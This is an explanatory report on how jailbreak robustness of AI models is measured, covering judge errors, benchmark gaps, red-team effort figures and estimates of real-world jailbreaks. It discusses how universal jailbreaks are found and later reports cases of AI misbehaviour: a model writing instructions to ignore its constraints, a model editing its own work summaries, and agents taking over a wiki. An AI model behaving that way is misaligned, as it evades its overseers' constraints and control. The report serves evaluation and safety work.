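Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate of harmful answers is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

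One jailbreak study found that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. The same study reported success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT. A customer comparing the two models would have reached opposite conclusions about which was safer, depending on the judge.

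A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

*α* = (reported rate − *F*) ÷ (*T* − *F*)

For Tarn, this correction gives the true rate of 1%. But at low rates, a small error in the estimate of how often the judge flags safe answers can change the result a lot. If the judge flagged 3.5% of safe answers instead of 3%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of less than 0.5%. When there are few reported successes, it is safer for qualified people to read every flagged answer, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many the judge missed.

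### What MLCommons found

MLCommons' resilience gap is the fall in a model's rate of safe answers under attack, so it measures how much jailbreaks add to the model's ordinary failures. Maple and colleagues sent each of their 264 requests, plain or jailbroken, as a single message in a new conversation. They implemented twelve attacks but analysed eleven, because their judge couldn't properly assess the other. They expect systems with added guardrails to do better than models without them. The overall gap was 7.57 percentage points, and the table gives the figures behind it for five of the eleven types of harm.

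| Type of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

All eleven types of harm had similar rates under attack, between about 15% and 23%. The gaps between these rates and those for plain requests differ mainly because the models refused plain requests much more often for some types of harm than for others. They almost always refused to help with violent crime, so jailbreaks had more refusals to overcome. A large gap can therefore reflect good ordinary safeguards, and a customer should also look at the rate under attack.

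Some of these figures are based on very few answers. Each of the eight models received 24 requests for each type of harm, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192. MLCommons chose requests that had produced unsafe answers from at least two of twelve systems in an earlier screening, and then favoured those that most of the systems had answered safely. The 11.08% is therefore the rate for requests selected this way, not for harmful requests in general.

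The overall average gap of 7.57 points describes neither small nor large models well. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. The previous version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points, but MLCommons warns against treating the fall as progress, because it had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge.

### Why some models looked safer under attack

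The three models with negative gaps were Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. They may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. They may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, a protection that could disappear in a more capable model. Maple and colleagues also suggest that a model may be robust, or that it may answer harmfully in a form the judge can't read, which would make the apparent improvement a measurement error.

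Chance could explain some small gaps. If a model gives unsafe answers to about 11% of 264 plain requests, and the requests are treated as a random sample, that figure alone has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B may therefore be weak evidence of a difference in either direction.

Testers could separate some of these explanations with a follow-up test that applies the same jailbreaks to harmless requests. If a model refuses these requests, it is reacting to the form of the message. If it responds with nonsense, it has failed to interpret the message. If it answers properly but still refuses the harmful versions, it is probably robust. Human reviewers could also check the disguised answers for harm that the judge missed. MLCommons says it may test separately for refusals triggered by jailbreak features.

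### MLCommons' own judge

When MLCommons checked the judge against human labels, it found that the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers. That rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because then even eight perfectly safe models would have had an unsafe rate of 37.9%. The reported unsafe rate under attack was about half that, and the most effective category of attack reached only 35.7%.

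The likely explanation is that the 859 answers used for the check were harder to judge than the benchmark's answers, many of which were presumably plain refusals. This is somewhat reassuring about the results, but it means nobody outside MLCommons can use the published error rates to correct the results. The human labels also have limits, because a single person labelled all but the first 40 answers. Nine people labelled those 40 and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe.

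MLCommons grades a model partly by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model, to offset some of the judge's error. A ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor". But false alarms push the ratio towards 1. With Tarn's judge, true rates of 1% for the reference and 4% for the tested model would be reported as 3.9% and 6.7%. The tested model would then look only 1.7 times as bad as the reference, rather than four times, and would be graded "Fair".

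False alarms affect the resilience gap less. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by (*T* − *F*). The reported gap is then too small, but false alarms can't create a gap where none exists. The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful, though, because MLCommons found that answers to jailbreaks were harder to judge than answers to plain requests.

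### The choice of requests and attack settings

A success rate also depends on whether the requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable reading of those policies. The other team had reported that attacks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova's team judged that answering one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven requests were borderline, and that two were clearly acceptable.

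Attacks also have adjustable settings, and researchers often publish only the result for the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue for reporting the whole distribution of results across settings. They ran one attack on three small open-weight models, using 36 combinations of settings and 100 requests.

| Model | Success with the best setting | Average of all 36 settings | Requests broken by at least one setting |
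|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They summarise the difference between the best and average results as

variant sensitivity = (best − average) ÷ best

This measure is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For Mistral 7B it is (81 − 15.9) ÷ 81, or about 0.80. The last column of the table is called union coverage. The success rate of a second attack, tested on two of the models, varied less between settings, but combining the settings still raised it 18 or 19 percentage points above that of the best single setting.

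Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that attacks succeed on different requests under different settings, so a developer who fixes only what the best setting revealed will miss requests that succeed under others. They still think the best result matters and want researchers to keep reporting it. Critics could argue that it is the right one to publish, because an attacker will use whatever works best.

The study's two additional measures are easy to misread. The average depends on which settings the tester includes, and 15 of the 36 never worked on Mistral 7B. Dropping those 15 raises the average from 15.9% to 27.3% without making the attack any more dangerous. Union coverage allows an attacker 36 tries at each request, while the result for the best setting allows only one. Some of the additional successes may come just from trying again, and the study doesn't compare union coverage with 36 tries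 at the best setting.

The case for publishing all of these figures is stronger when a developer tests its own model, because the developer wants a low number, unlike a researcher with a new attack, who wants a high one. The developer of a model like Llama 3.1 8B could truthfully report 2.7%, 17% or 43% from the same experiment. A customer who saw only the 2.7% would think the model much safer than a customer who saw only the 43%.

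### Harmless requests that safeguards block

Because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on any of these tests, testers need a second figure:

wrongful block rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ harmless requests sent

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The pairs help test whether a model is reacting to suspicious words, because such a model will tend to refuse both requests. Some pairs are debatable, since companies disagree about whether a model should answer certain borderline questions.

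Small changes in the wrongful block rate affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose Tarn receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A stricter classifier cuts the success rate of harmful requests from 2% to 1%, but raises the wrongful block rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. It prevents ten harmful answers and blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests. That may be a good trade if the ten answers concern biological weapons, but not if they concern software piracy. Someone who saw only the success rate would think the classifier had improved, and would not know about the additional wrongful blocks.

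The wrongful block rate also depends on which harmless requests are tested. Matched pairs are difficult cases, so they'll produce a higher rate than everyday use. A chemistry teacher would learn more from the matched rate, and a company that wants a model to summarise emails would learn more from the everyday one. Counts of how often safeguards trigger, such as those Anthropic publishes, can't replace either figure because they mix justified blocks with mistaken ones.

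A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also block some harmless messages. MLCommons suspects that this would do society little harm, presumably because few people phrase innocent questions that way. It is probably right about most users, but novelists and security researchers might disagree. Testers could measure the effect by applying jailbreaks to the harmless half of each pair.

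### What a published rate must state

Nguyen and colleagues list everything another team would need to repeat a test, including the text of each request and the full sequence of prompts and answers. For dangerous subjects, a company would have to share much of that only with vetted reviewers. But readers need far less information to interpret a rate. The table lists a reasonable minimum, with an invented statement for Tarn's smaller model.

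| What to state | Tarn's statement |
|---|---|
| The system, its version, and which safeguards were on | The full product as customers used it in March, with its classifiers on |
| The requests, and how the tester chose them | 300 requests about chemical weapons, which two chemists confirmed would be harmful to answer |
| The attacks, in broad terms, and how the tester chose their settings | Eight known classes of attack, each with the settings that worked best in a trial on other requests |
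| The attempts allowed, and whether the rate counts attempts or requests | 20 attempts at each request, with harmful answers in 1% of attempts and on 4% of requests |
| The definition of success | Specific, usable help with making a weapon |
| The judge and its errors on this system | An automated judge, with chemists reading every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many it missed |
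| The margin of error | About 2 percentage points either way on the 4% |
| The wrongful block rate | 3% of 300 harmless chemistry questions on matching topics |

In this example, 60 of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 12 of the 300 requests. If every attempt had carried the same 1% chance, about 18% of the requests would have succeeded at least once in 20 attempts. Only 4% did, so the successes cluster in a few requests, and Tarn's engineers should look for what those requests have in common. Tarn could add the share of requests that succeeded within one, five and ten attempts to show how much persistence helps. It could publish all these figures without revealing a prompt or a harmful answer.

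## How much effort a jailbreak takes to find

A success rate averages over all the attacks a tester tried, including the weak ones, but an attacker needs only one that works. Some testers therefore measure how many hours or dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

The same overall success rate can reflect very different levels of danger. Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks on Tarn 2, using each on the same large set of requests, and 2% of all attempts succeed. If every attack works 2% of the time, an attacker needs about 50 tries on average for each answer. But if one attack always works and the other 49 never do, an attacker going through the list will find it after about 25 tries on average, and can then use it to get Tarn 2 to answer almost any request.

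If a jailbreak takes *F* hours to find and each question takes *u* hours to ask with it, getting *m* answers takes

*F* + *m* × *u*

Suppose an attacker wants answers to 60 questions, and each takes a minute to ask. With a universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find, the attacker finishes in eight hours. Narrow jailbreaks are quicker to find, but if each one takes half an hour and works on only one question, the attacker needs 31 hours. Testers therefore time the search for universal jailbreaks, although someone who wanted a single answer would probably look for a narrow one.

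Effort figures cover only *F*, which depends on the searcher's skill, tools and access to the model.

### Hours of expert time

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Davies works, has run on leading models since November 2023. UK AISI has broken every system it tested, so models can be compared by how long its experts needed to break them, but not by whether they succeeded.

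Davies reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose roughly 40-fold in six months, from about 10 minutes to over seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a rise between model generations, which makes it sound broader than it was. Davies also said that, on one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, so a bank worried about fraud would learn very little from the five-hour figure.

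The effort also varies by developer. Among the latest models at the time of the talk, some took the team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. According to the published summary of the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Davies also checked whether models become harder to jailbreak as they get smarter. Using results from an attack competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, he compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (the summary gives an R² of 0.097). Davies credits the large improvements to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. The correlation alone can't prove that. The difference between five hours and 10 minutes is better evidence, because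 both figures come from the same model on different subjects, so general intelligence can't explain it.

He calls time a rough metric, and his comparison of the two models shows why. The ten minutes for the older model was only the time needed to try an attack that was already public, while the seven hours for the newer one included finding an attack that worked. If nobody had published the earlier attack, jailbreaking the older model might have taken much longer. Now that the team has a jailbreak for the newer model, using it again would presumably take minutes.

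The people searching for jailbreaks can also get better at it. Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the team improved during those six months, the 40-fold rise understates how much the safeguards improved. Better attacks can also make an unchanged model easier to break. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so effort figures from before then may be too high for an attacker who has that method.

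CNAS thinks that this technique made jailbreaks easier to find again, and reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That is close to the seven hours Davies had reported for a model the year before. The similar times don't show that safeguards had failed to improve, since the institute was testing a different model and had better tools.

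The institute's results on the next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were similar. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks that the model carried out with software tools, and they didn't seem to make the model less skilled. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release.

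OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also states that the company spent over 700,000 computing hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000. If much of this searching came before the institute's tests, it missed jailbreaks that a few experts found within hours. The figure shows how hard OpenAI looked, but it is a poor guide to how long someone else would need to find a jailbreak.

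### FAR.AI's prices

The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak depends heavily on who is looking. FAR.AI tried to compare models more fairly by running the same attacks on each one and reporting the cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which could combine in over 100 million ways. A program put together 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

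The team tested each attack on five types of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, it began with eight requests for each type and dropped any attack that worked on fewer than half of them. It repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining attacks on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests for at least one type of harm.

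| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The two middle columns show how much skill matters. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert's attacks were therefore about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, so skill mattered more on the better-protected model. The expert results come from one person, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

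The effort also depends on the tools used, and the prices exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the prices as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, rather than a market price.

The same results can give different cost estimates, depending on the calculation. The $58 for Grok, like the $24 for cyberattacks alone, is what the team spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks those attacks produced. But an attacker would stop after finding one jailbreak and have to pay to confirm that it was reliable. Ten near-copies of the same jailbreak are also less useful than ten different ones. When Timm and colleagues allow for all this, the cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok rises to $206 for an attacker who weeds out weak candidates with a quick test, and to $954 for one who tests every candidate fully.

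The order of the four models is the same under all three calculations, but the order of the subjects changes. By simple division, cyberattacks are the subject on which Grok takes the least effort to jailbreak. By the other two calculations, they take the most effort of its four breakable subjects. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the claim that cyber is Grok's weakest subject.

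A company with a bad result could object that some jailbreaks are more severe than others, and that a count of 63 doesn't reflect this. Timm and colleagues reply that any universal jailbreak for harms this serious is a reason to improve the safeguards. That is a good answer to a developer who wants to dismiss the whole result, but a customer still can't tell whether Grok's 63 jailbreaks are individually more severe than Gemini's 18.

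### What a result of zero shows

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 1,500 attacks, but it may still be possible to jailbreak them. As with repeated attempts at one request, if each randomly drawn attack has a chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When none of *n* random attacks succeeds, statisticians usually ask how large the success rate *p* could be before that result would happen less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, the answer is about 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three. For 1,000 attacks, that is 0.3%.

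Even a rate of 0.3% can mean many jailbreaks when there are many possible attacks. FAR.AI's building blocks combine in over 100 million ways. If the random sample represents them fairly, the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 of these combinations being universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5.

The rule also gives a limit only for attacks sampled in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out one powerful kind, attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because they would take too many resources to run on this scale. They describe their standard as a minimum that a model can meet without being secure.

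GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's fixed search in July, although the UK institute's experts had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before its launch. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, but FAR.AI found none about two months later. Claude Fable 5's record is partly similar. CNAS reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with that model within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

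These pairs of results don't contradict each other. The developers had time to strengthen their safeguards between the two sets of tests, and OpenAI had already dealt with the specific attacks the institute reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. The version FAR.AI tested may therefore have been harder to break, but FAR.AI's search didn't include the kinds of attack most likely to show whether it was.

The figure of over $14,200 needs the same care. It comes from the rule of three, which implies that an attacker drawing random attacks would need at least 333 on average. Grok 4.5 has the same figure for biology as Claude Fable 5 has for everything, so it mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. It is probably also too high for an attacker trying to save money. Screening out weak candidates first cuts the typical estimate for Gemini from $3,300 to $393 but barely changes the $14,200, even though it should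 save money there too. An attacker could also hire an expert, and six hours at $200 an hour would cost $1,200.

A strict judge can also produce zeros. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones overall, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the answers from every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the judge counted ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. But they still make the absence of any in Grok 4.5 weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

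The same comparison with human labels included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None was a successful jailbreak, so the comparison couldn't show how often the judge misses jailbreaks on those companies' models. Such misses are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 385 to zero, but the judge could still have missed a few jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's 1,700 hours

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,700 hours attacking its newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four versions. Red-teamers in a bounty programme tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers called a flaw high-risk if it produced at least six answers, each with at least half the detail an unprotected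 model would give.

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Flaws that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final version had the lowest rate but also the fewest attempts. If it had been as weak as the version before it, the red-teamers would have found about 1.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none nearly half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations probably understate the uncertainty because they treat attempts as independent. In practice, red-teamers learn from their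 failures and often refine one idea over many attempts. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty along the way, so the versions weren't tested under quite the same conditions.

The zero in the last column also depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe one as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The flaw in the final version let through answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it would arguably count, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported either one universal jailbreak or none. Six out of eight is also exactly FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, though FAR.AI used far more questions.

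That flaw took 30 hours to find, but the red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours in total and found only one. Thirty hours may be a fair estimate for a talented or lucky attacker, while 1,736 is closer to what an average participant would need. If a company reports only the time that successful searchers took, it leaves out everyone who gave up and makes its model look easier to break than it is for most people. Reporting only the total makes the model look harder to break than it is for the best attackers.

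The rule of three also applies to hours. No jailbreak got all eight answers in 1,736 hours of effort, which is consistent with an average of one for about every 580 hours of similar effort. Ten people working full time would reach that total in about a week and a half. A hobbyist would probably give up long before then, but a government or a well-funded criminal group might not.

The version with two classifiers in sequence is the clearest example of how a count of zero can mislead. Bounty participants found no jailbreak that got all eight answers from it, in almost three times as many attempts as they made on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. If Anthropic had published only the bounty result, readers would not have known that these jailbreaks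 existed.

In some ways, red-teamers have an easier job than real attackers. They made about 114 attempts an hour on the final version, a pace that would probably get an ordinary customer banned. The bounty didn't measure how much extra effort it would take to avoid a ban.

Like a success rate, an effort figure can improve simply because a company blocks more of everything. Anthropic's result didn't come from refusing everybody, because the final version flagged only 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system the company had described a year earlier. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and concedes that they can get in the way of innocent users. FAR.AI's prices don't account for how often safeguards block innocent users.

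Anthropic's zero is still much better evidence than a zero from untested searchers, because the same kind of bounty had found four jailbreaks that got all eight answers from the previous generation. Other companies could test their searchers deliberately. Before testing Tarn 2, Tarn could give its red-teamers an older model with a jailbreak it already knows about, and time how long they take to find it. If most found it within ten hours, another 500 hours on Tarn 2 without success would be worth reporting. If none found it, Tarn would need better red-teamers before it could learn much from a zero.

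## Counting jailbreaks in real use and what the law requires

The number of users who jailbreak a model matters more to potential victims than any test result, including the hours of red-teaming that show how hard the model is to break. It is also the hardest jailbreak statistic to get, because a company can count only the jailbreaks it detects.

### Detected and actual jailbreaks

Suppose Tarn and Quill each handle 10 million requests in a year, and each defines a successful jailbreak as a request that gets past the safeguards and produces harmful help. Tarn 2 has 100 successful jailbreaks, and Tarn detects 90% of them. Quill's model has 500, and Quill detects 10%. Tarn therefore reports 90 successful jailbreaks and Quill reports 50, although Quill had five times as many.

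The relationship is

reported count = actual count × share detected

A customer who knew that Quill detected 10% of cases could divide 50 by 0.1 to get the true total of 500. But Quill doesn't know what share it detects, because calculating that requires the number of cases it missed.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose that the following year Quill halves the number of successful jailbreaks to 250 and raises its detection rate to 50%. It would report 125, up from 50, and a journalist would probably write that jailbreaks had more than doubled. A manager who expects that headline has a reason not to improve monitoring.

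False alarms inflate the count, as they do in testing. If Tarn's monitoring wrongly flags one innocent request in 10,000, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a year, compared with 90 real detections. Somebody has to read the flagged requests before Tarn can publish a count of jailbreaks.

### Estimating the cases a company misses

Tarn could test its monitoring by having staff jailbreak Tarn 2 from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and counting how many cases the team finds. If the team found 160 of 200, Tarn could estimate that it detects 80% of jailbreaks. But staff would mostly use methods they already knew, and the team has probably built its tools around the same methods. Real users with a new method may be much harder to spot, so the 80% is more likely to be too high than too low.

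Reviewers could also read requests chosen at random, whether or not the monitoring had flagged them. This avoids relying on the detection tools, but successful jailbreaks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is a successful jailbreak, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Sampling more heavily from requests that nearly triggered a flag would reduce the reading, but it would reveal little about jailbreaks that look entirely innocent. Reading customers' messages on this scale would also raise privacy objections.

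Biologists have a cheaper way to count animals they can't see. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, and then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Tarn could do the same with two detectors. Suppose a classifier finds 60 successful jailbreaks, a separate review of suspicious accounts finds 50, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The classifier has then found 20 of the account review's 50 cases, or 40%. If the two detectors work independently, the classifier should have found about 40% of all the jailbreaks, so the total is about

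60 ÷ 0.4 = 150

More generally,

estimated total = (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that each detector found and *m* is the number that both found. Tarn's detectors found 90 different cases between them, so about 60 escaped both. The estimate is rough even if the detectors are independent. By a standard formula, the 95% range runs from about 109 to 186.

Detectors are seldom independent, though, because they tend to catch the same careless users who copy well-known prompts and miss the same patient experts. Suppose there were another 200 jailbreaks that neither detector could recognise. The lists would still contain 60 and 50 cases with 20 in common, and Tarn would still estimate 150 when the true total was 350. The people behind those 200 would probably include the most skilled attackers, whom Tarn most needs to know about.

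The estimate can also be too high. If Tarn closes an account as soon as the classifier flags it, the account review is less likely to find the same case, and the overlap shrinks. An overlap of 10 instead of 20 would double the estimate to 300.

Tarn would do better to combine sources that work in different ways, such as a classifier, police inquiries and reports from outside researchers, because two classifiers trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same cases. With lists of cases from three or more sources, statisticians can look for pairs of lists that overlap more than chance would predict and adjust the estimate. The estimate will still leave out cases that none of the sources could detect, so it is usually safer to treat it as a minimum.

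Tarn has good reason to keep its detection rate secret, but publishing both its 90 detections and its estimated total of 150 would reveal the rate, because anyone could divide one by the other. Tarn could instead publish only the estimated total and its range, and show the detected count to an auditor.

### Requests, users or attempts

To publish a rate, a company has to choose what to divide its count by. Suppose that Tarn's 10 million requests came from a million users, and that 400 of them made 2,000 jailbreak attempts. Of those attempts, 100 succeeded, and the successful ones came from 40 users. Tarn could honestly publish any of four rates.

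| What Tarn divides by | Rate | What could lower it without better safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 in 10 million, or 0.001% | More ordinary customers |
| All users | 40 in a million, or 0.004% | More ordinary customers, or people opening second accounts |
| Jailbreak attempts | 100 in 2,000, or 5% | One person sending thousands of hopeless attempts |
| Users who attempted a jailbreak | 40 in 400, or 10% | An influx of curious beginners |

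Dividing the number of jailbreaks by all requests gives the lowest rate, but it is the least useful way to measure them. If Tarn's customers sent twice as many harmless requests next year, such as for recipes and email summaries, the rate would roughly halve even though just as many people had obtained harmful help.

Attempts are a better denominator for judging safeguards, because the result resembles an attack success rate measured on real attackers. However, a few unusual users can distort it. If one hobbyist ran a script that made 10,000 failed attempts, Tarn's rate would fall from 5% to 0.8%. Failures are also easier to detect than successes, because a refusal or a block leaves a record, while a successful jailbreak has got past at least some of the safeguards. If Tarn detected all 1,900 failures but only half of the 100 successes, it would report 50 in 1,950, or 2.6%.

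Users are hard to count as well. One attacker can open many accounts, and one business account can serve thousands of people. For a danger such as a chemical attack, the number of people who got serious help matters more than any of these rates. If a company published its estimated totals of successes, attempts and users, readers could calculate whichever rate they wanted, but the company might not want competitors to know how much traffic it has.

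### What developers publish about real use

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These are mainly case studies of what a user or group was trying to do and how the company responded, often by closing accounts. They are useful evidence that a kind of misuse exists. But each company chooses which cases to describe, and can describe only those it has found, so readers can't tell how common misuse is or how much of it involved a jailbreak.

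Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it has banned. A ban total is an even worse estimate of the jailbreak rate, because a company may ban people for spam, payment fraud or a failed jailbreak attempt. The total can also count one person with 20 accounts 20 times, and it misses anyone whose jailbreak went unnoticed. A rise could therefore mean more misuse or better detection.

None of the developers' figures described so far measures how often jailbreaks succeed in real use. The closest are Anthropic's figures for how often its safeguards trigger, which leave out every jailbreak the safeguards missed.

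Developers do draw on evidence from real use internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice.

International reporting schemes haven't filled the gap. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* contains the company's answers to a voluntary questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One question is about the practices the company uses to identify vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. A company can answer it fully by describing its methods, without giving any counts.

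### OpenAI's framework for model misbehaviour

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a new way of disclosing failures. The framework covers misalignment, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. It therefore concerns what models do on their own, whereas a jailbreak is something a user does to a model.

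One of the six cases OpenAI released with the framework could be mistaken for a user's jailbreak. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* describes an unreleased research model that wrote such instructions into its own notes. No user had attacked it, so the case doesn't belong in a count of users' jailbreaks, despite the headline.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had waited to combine several cases into one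 report.

The framework is also meant to get reports out before OpenAI has fully solved the problem. Tarn could adopt similar deadlines for confirmed universal jailbreaks, provided that the early report disclosed only that the jailbreak existed and the type of harm. Tarn could withhold the method until the jailbreak was fixed.

OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. According to ITPro, for example, the company found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work. Nobody can tell whether 27 is a lot without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked and how many edits it missed. Readers need the equivalent figures to interpret a count of jailbreaks.

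The company also decides what to leave out. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that the six cases are not a full account of what OpenAI knows, and that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew but didn't disclose it, and OpenAI later said it hadn't considered the takeover a security incident.

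The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that no industry-wide standard exists for such disclosures and that it hopes its framework will be a first step towards one. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's process was a step in the right direction but remained internal and voluntary. A jailbreak count that a company published by choice would have the same limits, so it matters what the law requires.

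### Whether a jailbreak is an incident under US state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The laws put further duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in almost the same words.

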